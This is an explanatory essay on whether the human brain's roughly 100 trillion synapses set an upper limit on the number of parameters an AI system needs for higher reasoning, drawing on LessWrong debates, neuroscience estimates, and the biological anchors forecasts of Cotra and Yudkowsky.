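# Does the human brain set an upper limit on the number of parameters needed for higher reasoning?

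## The argument and the background it needs

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contain large numbers of adjustable values, or parameters. The human brain offers evidence about how many a system needs for higher reasoning, the multi-step abstract thought that people use in mathematics, planning and science. It can reason in this way, and neuroscientists estimate that it has about 100 trillion connections. Some people conclude that a learning system needs no more adjustable connections than that. Many of them add that the real requirement is probably far lower, because human reasoning appeared late in evolution and the brain is unlikely to be a compact design for it.

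Size seems to matter for intelligence in both brains and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* gives the usual reasons: people with bigger brains have higher IQs on average, and artificial networks with more parameters do better on standard tests. Neither observation establishes how large a brain or network must be for higher reasoning.

### Neurons, synapses and parameters

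A neuron is a nerve cell that signals electrically. Its branching dendrites collect input from other cells, and when enough excitation arrives, the neuron fires, sending a brief voltage pulse down a long fibre, the axon, to other cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. At most synapses, the pulse releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving neuron either more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength, meaning how much they affect the receiving neuron. Experience can change this strength, and most neuroscientists think such changes make up a large part of learning.

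A parameter is an adjustable number in an artificial neural network, which consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂, … from other units, multiplies each one by a parameter called a weight (w₁, w₂, …), adds the products and applies a fixed function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). If each of 1,000 units feeds the same 1,000 units in the next layer, the connections between them have a million weights. During training, a learning algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. A model with "7 billion parameters" has 7 billion such numbers. The University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page explains that together they encode whatever the model has absorbed about language, knowledge and reasoning.

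Weights resemble synapses because artificial neural networks borrowed from neuroscience. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) that artificial intelligence got its basic idea from neuroscience, namely that a big network of simple elements can do complicated things by changing the strengths of its connections. He added that the idea is not very plausible at first sight, and that people explored it because of neuroscience. A synapse and a weight each belong to one connection, scale the signal that passes along it, and keep a trace of past learning. In the discussion of *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, one participant reasoned that a synapse represents at least one parameter, since connections can differ in strength.

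Prominent researchers count one synapse as one parameter. In a February 2024 interview quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a house cat about 800 million neurons, multiplied by 2,000 to get its synapses, and called the result equivalent to the number of parameters in a large language model. The product is 1.6 trillion, so by this count the largest language models of the time were about the size of a cat's brain. In a television interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton compared the roughly one trillion connections in the biggest chatbots with the human brain's 100 trillion. He inferred that the chatbots have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections, because they know far more than any person does.

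The figure of 100 trillion (10¹⁴) is a round number. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* puts the total at 180 to 320 trillion synapses and describes it as much less certain than the number of neurons. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) gives a lower estimate for only the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which has 16 billion neurons. It assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron, the low end of a range that goes up to 10,000. That gives 16 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

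### Human and chimpanzee brains

The claim that human reasoning came from enlarging an older kind of brain rests on a comparison with the chimpanzee, our closest living relative along with the bonobo. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) reports that the average adult human brain weighs 1,400 grams, with most people's between 1,200 and 1,600. The chimpanzee average, from a study of 42 captive animals, is 390 grams, so the average human brain weighs about 3.6 times as much.

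The difference in body size does not account for this. In Pittella's figures the brain makes up 2 percent of the weight of a 70-kilogram person and about 0.7 percent of a 54-kilogram male chimpanzee. Scientific American's *Don't Brag about Your Large Brain, Pres. Trump* offers a homelier measure: an empty human skull would hold about three pints of beer, and a chimpanzee's less than one. The gap in neurons is of a similar order, some 86 billion against an estimated 28 billion according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*

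The human and chimpanzee lineages separated roughly seven million years ago. Brains of some kind have existed for about 600 million years, so whatever distinguishes human thought from chimpanzee thought arose in little more than the last 1% of that time.

### The exchange of 2025

In the summer of 2025, a LessWrong post, *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, set off the discussion in which the argument took the form examined here. The author, listed under the pseudonym Testingthewaters in *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of that year's forecasts, complained that people who work on AI safety had concentrated too heavily on large language models and were ignoring a rival line of research.

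Testingthewaters pointed out that nearly all leading models learn offline. Their developers train them in separate phases, then release them with fixed parameters. The models also learn out of sequence, from random samples of a huge collection of text, whereas people learn continuously from a single stream of experience. The rival research aimed to make networks learn as people do, and Testingthewaters expected it to produce a small model with the language ability of GPT-4 within six months. The most promising candidate was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network of only 27 million parameters that had scored well on a set of abstract visual puzzles.

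A sceptical reader objected that most new designs fail to scale up and asked for better reasons. Testingthewaters replied that the best arguments were already in the post, but added that the human brain is "an existence proof" for learning algorithms that run continuously and use experience very efficiently. On this view, the brain shows that such algorithms are possible, so nobody should be surprised if engineers arrive at a similar one. Testingthewaters credited Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, with similar intuitions in the series that opens with *Foom and Doom 1*. The sceptic had read some of the series and disagreed with it on the same grounds.

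The post also argued from energy use, noting that a brain runs on about as much power as a lightbulb. Another reader called this a non sequitur, arguing that AI models use so much power because today's hardware is far less efficient than the brain, not because of the models' size or the quality of their algorithms. The reader added that fully emulating a brain would require the world's largest supercomputer.

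Another commenter thought that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was probably ten to a hundred times smaller than the brain. The commenter could explain that gap, because o3 still lacked some very basic human abilities and its training had perhaps found some efficiencies. But 27 million parameters was so many factors of ten below the brain that the commenter was "expecting a gotcha". At two bytes each, 27 million parameters take up 54 megabytes, which leaves very little room for knowledge of the world. The commenter suggested that the model might be specialized, and that its makers had tuned it for a handful of tests.

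This objection uses the brain as a rough guide to how large a reasoning system must be. The reply was that the brain may be "closer to an upper bound rather than a lower bound" on the parameters that higher reasoning requires. The reasons given were that higher reasoning evolved in humans over a short period, and that people speculate it came about mostly through scaling up the chimpanzee brain. Such a history would leave the brain very far from optimised for reasoning. So, to whatever extent factors other than scale contribute to reasoning, smaller brains could do it too. The brain is therefore evidence that a certain scale is about sufficient for higher reasoning, but not that this scale is necessary.

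### The argument in six premises

The reply ran to only a few sentences and gave no figures. A comment that answered it supplied them: people often estimate the brain at 10¹⁴ synapses, "which would be a 100T model, give or take" (100T meaning 100 trillion parameters). With the figures put in, the argument has these steps, the last two of which are inferences from what precedes them:

1. The human brain performs higher reasoning with about 10¹⁴ synapses.
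2. A synapse is worth about one parameter.
3. Higher reasoning appeared in a short evolutionary time.
4. It came mostly from enlarging an ape-like brain.
5. So the brain is far from optimised for higher reasoning.
6. So fewer parameters than the brain's equivalent could suffice.

Premises 1 and 2 give the upper bound. The minimum sufficient size, N, is the smallest number of parameters with which some system could perform higher reasoning. If the brain reasons with 10¹⁴ synapses and each is worth one parameter, then N is at most 10¹⁴. This step does not depend on how the brain evolved or how long that took. It does depend on how many parameters a synapse is worth. If each were worth ten, the bound would rise to 10¹⁵, and if each were worth a tenth of one, it would fall to 10¹³.

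Premises 3 to 5 support the further claim that the bound is loose, meaning that N is well below the brain's own size. The idea is that natural selection improves a design by acting on many variants over many generations. Vision and movement have been refined this way for hundreds of millions of years. If reasoning is recent and arose because an existing kind of brain grew, selection has had little time to produce other wiring or learning rules that might do the same work with less tissue. The commenter called the enlargement of the chimpanzee brain speculation, but neuroscience has a similar idea. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reviews the cell counts that led Herculano-Houzel to describe the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain.

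A reader can accept the upper bound but reject the claim that it is loose. Even if all six steps are correct, they show only that N is below 10¹⁴, not how far below.

The commenter who supplied the figures would be "only mildly surprised" to learn that someone had fitted human-level general intelligence into 1 trillion parameters, a hundredth of the brain's number. They would be interested in a claim to have built a weak form of it with 30 billion, and strongly sceptical of a claim to have done so with 4 billion. At 30 million, about one three-millionth of the brain's number, they were deeply suspicious of any general model with language and a reasonable knowledge of the world. They also cautioned, regarding premise 2, that single neurons have internal parameters besides their synapses.

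Another participant looked more closely at the evolutionary steps. A chimpanzee-sized brain with the same architecture (the fixed plan of its wiring) is evidently not sufficient for higher reasoning. The last stretch of human evolution was short, but it followed a far longer period in which evolution built minds that learn efficiently from experience as they go. Human-built networks have also had only a short development. They may have compensating advantages, such as backpropagation (the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight) and training one system on many streams of data in parallel, but the participant was unsure whether these make up for the shorter development time.

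This type of reasoning predates 2025. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) asked what can be learned from the brain about the computing power *sufficient* to match its abilities, consulting more than 30 experts and considering four methods of estimation. Carlsmith measured computing power in arithmetic operations per second, which is a system's speed, whereas the LessWrong thread counted parameters.

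The dispute continued in June 2026, when Sloan wrote in *The secret of lightness* (2026) that a capable "programmatic reasoner" of about 30 billion parameters should be possible. Sloan raised the brain's hundreds of trillions of synapses as a fair objection, but answered that language models are not brains, so we should expect them to have different abilities and different numbers. Sloan therefore does not measure models against the brain, whereas the LessWrong reply does and treats the brain as an upper limit.

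### What counts as higher reasoning

Nobody in the thread defined higher reasoning. It usually means multi-step abstract thought, such as working through a proof, planning a project or designing an experiment, as distinct from perception, movement and stored knowledge. The term is still vague, and the participants moved between it and related ideas. Some wrote of human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence), which covers nearly everything a person can do with the mind. The worry about 54 megabytes is mostly that such a small file cannot hold many facts, which is a limit on knowledge rather than reasoning. Yet the two are hard to separate in practice, since a mathematician working through a proof relies on dozens of remembered theorems.

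The lower boundary of "higher reasoning" is also vague. In the interview that Language Log quotes, LeCun credited cats with planning complex actions and with "some level of reasoning". If that counts, a brain with 1.6 trillion synapses is enough for higher reasoning, and the upper limit falls by a factor of about sixty. But the evolutionary premises place the origin of higher reasoning in the human line, after it split from the chimpanzee line, so they need a stricter definition that covers only what people can do and chimpanzees cannot. Following a ten-step proof meets that definition, but much everyday planning may not.

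## What one example can show about the smallest sufficient size

If one system with N parameters can do higher reasoning, then N parameters are enough, so the smallest sufficient number is N or less.

The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane weighed about 275 kilograms without its pilot. Someone who saw it take off, and who had never seen a bird or an insect, could conclude that the minimum weight for flight was at most 275 kilograms. They could not conclude that the minimum was close to that, because the Wrights wanted to carry a person and had not looked for the lightest thing that flies. A mosquito weighs two or three milligrams, so the observer's bound was too high by a factor of about a hundred million.

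To say more, the observer would need other evidence. Setting a lower bound on the weight needed for flight requires examples of lighter machines that failed to fly, and some reason to think they failed because of their weight rather than their design. Estimating the minimum requires knowledge of the builders, such as how hard the Wrights tried to save weight. People who argue about the brain use both kinds of evidence. They cite the chimpanzee as an animal with a smaller brain that lacks higher reasoning, and they rely on premises about how strongly evolution favored smaller brains.

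### Three minima

The minimum also depends on which systems count. It could mean the smallest of all possible systems, whether or not anyone knows how to build it. An engineer is more likely to mean the smallest system that people know how to build, for example by training today's kind of network on text. It could also mean the smallest system that can learn to reason from no more data than a person takes in over a lifetime.

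The brain is a possible system, so the upper bound from premises 1 and 2 applies to the minimum over all possible systems. This minimum is only meaningful if the system has to finish in a reasonable time. A short program with no trained parameters can eventually prove any provable theorem by listing every possible proof in order and checking each one, but for most interesting theorems this would take far too long. In less extreme cases, using more computing in place of parameters does work in practice. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a study of how much computing advanced AI will need, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. It relied on enormous amounts of search, and its learned parameters only helped it judge positions.

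The brain does not set an upper limit on the smallest size sufficient for known methods, because no engineer knows how to build a brain. Those methods might need far more than 10¹⁴ parameters, or might fail at any size. Only a working machine can set this limit. A forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, recounted in Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), illustrates the problem. In 1988 Moravec studied the retina to estimate the brain's computing power, arrived at 10 trillion operations per second, and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Moravec may well have been right that 10 trillion operations per second are enough, but in 2008 nobody knew how to build human-level AI with them.

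The brain does set an upper limit on the smallest size sufficient to learn reasoning from a lifetime of data, since people learn to reason within one lifetime. Most large artificial systems don't test this limit because they trained on more than a lifetime of data. Cotra estimates that GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Cotra also notes that babies may be born with expectations about faces, language and the way objects behave, so the limit holds for learners that start with as much built in as a baby has. A network that starts from random values might need more than 10¹⁴ parameters to learn as much from the same experience.

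Considering only systems built with known methods, or only those trained on a lifetime of data, removes candidates, so it can raise the minimum size or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. In the 2025 exchange, the commenter distrusted a 27-million-parameter reasoner that a company had built with the methods of the day, while the reply about the brain concerned what is possible, so they could both be right.

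### Learning a skill and running it

A system may need more parameters to learn a skill than to use it afterwards. Children take years to learn long division, but the finished procedure fits on half a page. Similarly, developers can train a small model to copy a large one. The brain learns and reasons with the same synapses, so its size is an upper bound on the parameters needed for either, but using a learned skill could take far fewer than learning it. A small model that only runs what a larger one has learned would therefore be weak support for Testingthewaters's forecast, which was about a small network that learns for itself.

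The human genome, which guides the brain's development, holds about 750 megabytes of information, very little compared with the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. In one of Cotra's scenarios, engineers build a model with about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the genome, that does as much computing as a brain-sized network. Cotra doubted that they could design such a model soon, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per time step instead of the usual 1 to 100. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and she calculated that if genome-sized models were within reach, a mouse-like one that could pick up new video games quickly would cost only about $2.25 million to train. In 2020 nobody had made one. She gave the genome-sized scenario a probability of about 10 percent.

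### The chimpanzee objection

One participant in the 2025 exchange objected that a chimpanzee-sized brain with the same architecture evidently does not suffice. A lower bound requires an example of failure like this one. A chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a person. If the two brains differ only in size, the minimum for their shared architecture is between a third of a human brain and a whole one. Assuming that synapses increase in proportion to neurons, that is roughly 33 trillion to 100 trillion parameters.

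This range is narrow, which is a problem for the argument it comes from. Premise 4, that reasoning came mostly from enlarging an ape-like brain, was meant to help show that the brain is much larger than it needs to be. But stronger evidence that enlargement alone produced reasoning is also stronger evidence that the threshold for primate brains is just below human size. Evidence that the wiring changed too would better support the idea that a chimpanzee-sized brain could reason, because the new wiring might work in a smaller brain.

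The two claims are compatible if they concern different architectures. Primate brains could need nearly as many synapses as humans have, while some other design needs only a thousandth as many. The case for a loose bound then depends entirely on that other design, and comparing two primates gives no information about it. Premise 5 gives a reason to expect that better designs exist, but no smaller brain is known to reason.

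The lower bound is also uncertain, because some of chimpanzees' failure at higher reasoning may have nothing to do with their brains. They grow up without language or schools, and a person who grew up without either would not do much mathematics.

AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) bears on how far the ape threshold would carry over to a different architecture. It compared birds with primates, whose lineages separated more than 300 million years ago. Most of the mammalian cortex has six layers, with its neurons in vertical columns. The equivalent tissue in birds has clusters of neurons instead of layers and columns. The researchers chose a squirrel monkey and a macaw with just over 3 billion neurons each, and an owl monkey and a grey parrot with about half as many. They gave 83 people descriptions of each animal's behavior in the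 wild, removing where possible the details that would identify it as a bird or a primate. On balance, the participants judged the two animals with more neurons to be more intelligent, mainly because those animals used tools. They did not rate either birds or primates higher as a group.

This is weak evidence that the number of neurons matters more than their arrangement, because it consists of non-specialists' opinions about four animals, none of them close to capable of higher reasoning. If the pattern held up to human size, the ape threshold would also apply to bird-like brains, which would count against a loose bound. Even then, the comparison would be a poor guide to computers, because both kinds of brain are made of neurons.

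Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, is confident that a mind as capable as a human one could run on fewer operations than the brain usefully performs. One reason is that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about 100 sequential steps in a quick task and compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can take a billion steps in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a parallel one by doing the jobs in turn, but the reverse is not generally true. Synapses are also noisy, so exact arithmetic takes more synapses than transistors.

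Those arguments are about operations and apply only partly to parameters. A chip can send a signal through the same weights many times in the second or so that a person takes to answer a question. A brain answering that quickly would need separate synapses for many of those steps. This makes it plausible that some machine needs fewer parameters than the brain, but we can't infer from it how many fewer.

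### How forecasters turned the brain into an estimate

Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning roughly AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. She needed a best guess at the size of a model that engineers could actually train. An upper bound on what is possible could not provide that, so she had to add assumptions.

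Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computing power was 10¹⁵ operations per second. She allowed a machine ten times as much, 10¹⁶, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were cruder than the brain. She cited a comparison in which human-made devices typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter per input, and she estimated that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, and dividing 10¹⁶ by that gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central estimate was 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

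Cotra's result is close to common counts of the brain's synapses, but she did not get it by counting them. She expected a machine to need somewhat more than the brain does, whereas the LessWrong reply holds that less should be enough. She thought it quite unlikely that a model thousands of times smaller would be enough, because engineers' architectures would then have to be much more efficient than those natural selection had found, and she saw no strong reason to expect that. Premise 5 is meant to be such a reason. Much of the disagreement over size is about how efficient an architecture evolution found in this case.

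Cotra combined this estimate with several others into a forecast. Two of the others assumed nothing about the size of the model. One was based on the computing a brain does from birth to about age 32, about 10²⁴ operations, and the other on all the computing animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the forecast as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

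In an essay, Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy too differently from brains for that comparison to help, and Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently. He argues that the amount of computation a mind requires depends on how much its builders know, and that knowledge changes every year. Biology provides only one data point, the amount evolution needed with its own methods.

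The imaginary forecasters ask whether their calculation is at least a "soft upper bound". Yudkowsky answers that this assumes their kind of network can reach human intelligence, which he thought was probably false. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized figure, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. The forecasters reasonably object that if their figure is not an upper bound, he cannot also call it a predictable overestimate. He admits that there is "some justice" in this. The apparent contradiction comes from confusing the smallest size that would suffice for the best possible design with the smallest that would suffice for existing designs. Yudkowsky thinks the brain is larger than the best possible design needs to be, but that matching its size doesn't guarantee existing designs would succeed.

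In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, called the biological anchors method the best available "best guess estimate". His follow-up for sceptics, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, grants most of the criticisms and defends a more modest use. The method leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, so it cannot pick out the most likely year, but it can show which forecasts are hard to defend. These are bounds on dates, which depend on how fast computing gets cheaper as well as on the size of the model, so they are not bounds on the number of parameters.

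Cotra soon came to think the dates were too late, and by 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written in March 2026, she said that even the software forecasts she had made that January already felt much too conservative. The retrospective attributes most of the original error to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. Cotra had assumed a gain of about 30 percent a year, but the real figure was about 200 percent. Algorithmic progress and growth in computing together multiplied the useful total by 10.7 a year, instead of 3.6. With the newer growth figures, a later version of the model gives 2030.

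The dates are a poor test of the brain-sized estimate. The calculation spans about twelve orders of magnitude, so most other errors matter little compared with the growth rates. According to the retrospective, the forecast barely changes if one discards every anchor except a human-sized brain that handles tasks lasting hours to days. Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. The retrospective finds that scaling has mostly continued to work and that no new paradigm had replaced it by 2026, which goes against his guess about GPT. But he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Some forecasters have since stopped using the brain as their reference point. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the forecasters' original model bases the computing required for an automated programmer on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete.

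### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

The premises about evolution rely on Earth being a fair sample of what evolution does. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains why it may not be. The paper examines the argument that engineers should be able to create intelligence because blind evolution did, and compares two hypotheses. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level ones, and intelligent beings evolve on most planets with life. Under "Hard Intelligence", this takes so much luck that it happens on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Under either hypothesis, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

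The selection effect doesn't change the upper bound, since a brain that arose by a freak accident still reasons with 10¹⁴ synapses. But it weakens the inference from the brain's history to its quality. Premise 5, that a short period of selection produces a crude design, depends on ordinary luck. With extraordinary luck, our ancestors could have hit on an excellent design. Still, that luck only had to produce a brain that reasons, whether or not it was compact. The selection effect would favour a compact design only if a wasteful one would have needed a larger brain than an ape's body can feed.

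The weight we should give to the mere fact that we evolved depends on an unsettled question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms; if tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in some group. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 percent of people are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This favours tails by 100 to 1 before you look at the room number, which cancels the first effect and makes heads and tails equally likely.

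Someone who is equally confident in the two hypotheses about evolution and then applies the Self-Indication Assumption should consider Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence. This factor would overwhelm almost any evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Self-sampling alone, with evolved intelligent beings as the group, does not change the relative probability of the two hypotheses. Choosing between them then requires facts that observers were not bound to find.

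Our existence guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that octopuses did. The last ancestor we share with them was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also independently evolved complex learning, memory and tool use. These abilities therefore do not seem very hard to evolve from a primitive nervous system, unless the shared ancestor already had some rare, hidden advantage. This evidence does not extend to higher reasoning, which no other lineage has reached. That absence is hard to interpret, because the first species to reason at that level may prevent others from evolving the ability.

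The timing of our evolution provides further evidence. Shulman and Bostrom use the economist Robin Hanson's analogy of people who have an hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful attempts, all the hard locks take about the same time to open, however hard they are, and a similar amount of time is left at the end. The Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. If evolution had to pass many "hard steps", each expected to take longer than the planet's habitable life, we should have appeared closer to the end of that life. With seven such steps, only 21 percent of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours.

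Hard steps should therefore lie hundreds of millions of years apart, and Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. But a single improbable change in the brain's wiring during that time could be enough to make premise 4 false.

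## How many parameters the human brain is equivalent to

The upper bound of 10¹⁴ parameters assumes that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and that each is equivalent to about one parameter. Neuroscientists know the number of synapses to within a factor of ten, and probably better. They know much less about how many parameters one synapse is equivalent to, and estimates differ by a factor of more than a million.

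### Counting the synapses

The cortex has 16 billion neurons, so it has 1.6 × 10¹³ synapses if each neuron has 1,000 and 1.6 × 10¹⁴ if each has 10,000.

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, has about 70 billion neurons but adds few synapses. Nearly all of its neurons are granule cells, which are very small and receive only about five connections each, for a total of about 3.5 × 10¹¹. It also has around 15 million Purkinje cells with 10,000 to 100,000 synapses each, which add between 1.5 × 10¹¹ and 1.5 × 10¹². The cerebellum therefore has at most about 2 × 10¹² synapses. The other regions have roughly a billion neurons between them, which would add only 10¹³ synapses even at 10,000 each. The maximum for the whole brain is then about 1.7 × 10¹⁴.

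Published totals tend to be higher. AI Impacts' range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ starts just above this maximum. Most estimates fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, according to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). A standard neuroscience textbook gets that range by multiplying about 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 to 10,000 connections per neuron. The top of the range treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, although most of the brain's neurons are granule cells. Byrnes (2023) makes nearly the same objection in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and considers 10¹⁴ a far better guess than 10¹⁵.

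Electron microscopes can show individual synapses, but only in tiny samples. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) describes a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that took five microscopes almost six months to image and produced more than two million gigabytes of images. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a reconstruction of about the same volume of human cortex, which surgeons had removed from the temporal lobe of a woman with epilepsy. The team's software found about 150 million synapses. The whole cortex has a volume of roughly half a million cubic millimetres, so at that density it would have about 7.5 × 10¹³ synapses. One sample from one person can't establish the total, and the software misses some synapses, but the result falls within the range estimated by counting neurons and doesn't support a total of 10¹⁵.

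### How much one neuron computes

Real neurons do more than add up weighted inputs. Many of their synapses have NMDA receptors, which let in more current when the surrounding patch of dendrite is already excited. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether nearby synapses are active, so a single weight cannot describe it.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure how much this adds. They used a detailed computer simulation of a rat pyramidal neuron, a large type of cortical cell. They sent random signals to its synapses, recorded when it fired, and trained artificial networks to predict from the same signals whether it would fire in each millisecond. To check the method, they first imitated a much simpler textbook neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the sum reaches a threshold. A network with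 a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly.

The realistic cell was far harder to imitate. The researchers thoroughly searched ordinary networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, and found none that worked. They succeeded with a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters at successive moments in time. It had seven layers with 128 channels each and accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage. It scored 0.991 on a standard measure of how well it predicted firing, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

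The final version, published in *Neuron* in 2021, gives the required depth as five to eight layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021), most of the successful networks had about 1,000 artificial neurons. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

A ratio of 1,000 artificial neurons to one biological neuron suggests that premise 2 gives the brain far too few parameters. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) puts the size of the 2021 network at around 10 million parameters, or about 7,800 for each of the simulated cell's 1,278 synapses. At that rate, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would be equivalent to nearly 10¹⁸ parameters.

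But Spieler and colleagues suspected that the network had been so large because it was a poor match for the way a neuron works. They trained other types on the same simulated cell, to about the same accuracy in predicting when it fired:

| Type of network | Parameters | Parameters per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network (2021) | about 10 million | about 7,800 |
| LSTM, a standard network with a built-in memory | 266,000 | about 210 |
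| Their own design, with internal values that fade slowly | 53,000 | about 41 |
| The same design, with neighbouring synapses grouped into branches | 8,000 | about 6 |

The estimate for the same cell fell by a factor of more than 1,000, from 10 million parameters to 8,000. A cell's parameter equivalent is the number of parameters needed to do what it does. Since 8,000 are enough, the figure of 10 million no longer matters for the upper bound. A better design might need even fewer.

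The required size also depends on how closely the network must imitate the neuron. *Dendrites and Efficiency* contrasts the 2021 study with work from 2003, in which a two-layer network was enough to predict a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate, but only that. The network in the 2021 study predicted the timing of the neuron's pulses to the millisecond. Nobody knows whether reasoning needs that precision.

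These ratios do not apply to every neuron. *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* reports that a single layer that adds up its inputs matched a simulated granule cell with 95 percent accuracy. Human pyramidal neurons, however, may be more complex than those of rats. Simulations in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* suggest that the dendrites of one type of human cell can produce about 25 independent local pulses at once, compared with 14 in the rat. The 2021 study also compared one model with another, and a real neuron may do things that the simulation leaves out.

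### The missing reverse comparison

In the discussion of the study that followed *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* (St Jules, 2021), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving pointed out two problems with using the study to compare brains and machines. First, nobody had tried to measure how many biological neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network. Second, two systems can each be very inefficient at imitating the other simply because they work differently. A person with pencil and paper needs several minutes to do a multiplication that a calculator does at once, while a program that reproduced every movement of the person's hand would need a great deal of computing. Neither fact alone is enough to determine which is more powerful. Irving thought that allowing for this could easily reduce the ratio of 1,000 by a factor of ten.

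He also saw no reason to expect the ratio to stay the same for larger groups of neurons. Pyramidal neurons share much of their physics, for example, so a network that imitated a million of them might store one description of how dendrites behave, plus each cell's synaptic strengths. The number of parameters per synapse would then approach one. St Jules had first written that the study might mean people were underestimating brains by a factor of up to 1,000, but after the discussion considered a factor of 10 a reasonable guess.

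Another participant compared the neuron to a falling leaf. Predicting exactly where a leaf will land takes enormous computation, but this doesn't make the leaf a powerful computer, and for most purposes we only need to know that it will land somewhere below the branch. Unlike a leaf, a neuron computes different and useful things when its synapses change. Still, the experiment could not distinguish complexity that the brain uses from complexity that is merely hard to predict. The participant added that if one artificial neuron had been enough, this would have been strong evidence for a low figure. Since everyone expected biology to be hard to simulate, the finding that one was not enough was only weak evidence for a high figure.

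### Biological detail that may do no work

Byrnes thinks most of the extra complexity is useless. In the same discussion, he gave the example of a transistor, the tiny switch engineers use to build computer chips. A first approximation of its physical behaviour takes three equations with 22 parameters, but the chip's operation depends only on whether the switch is on or off. Similarly, his favourite paper on the role of dendrites in the cortex describes them as doing little more than simple logic, such as responding when two signals arrive together.

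Byrnes also gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that generally ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to make the program keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times as fast. Yet in the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs could already play the same games using less faithful programs that sometimes got a few pixels wrong. Byrnes expects that anyone who understands the brain's learning algorithms could similarly reduce the computation needed by programming them directly instead of simulating neurons.

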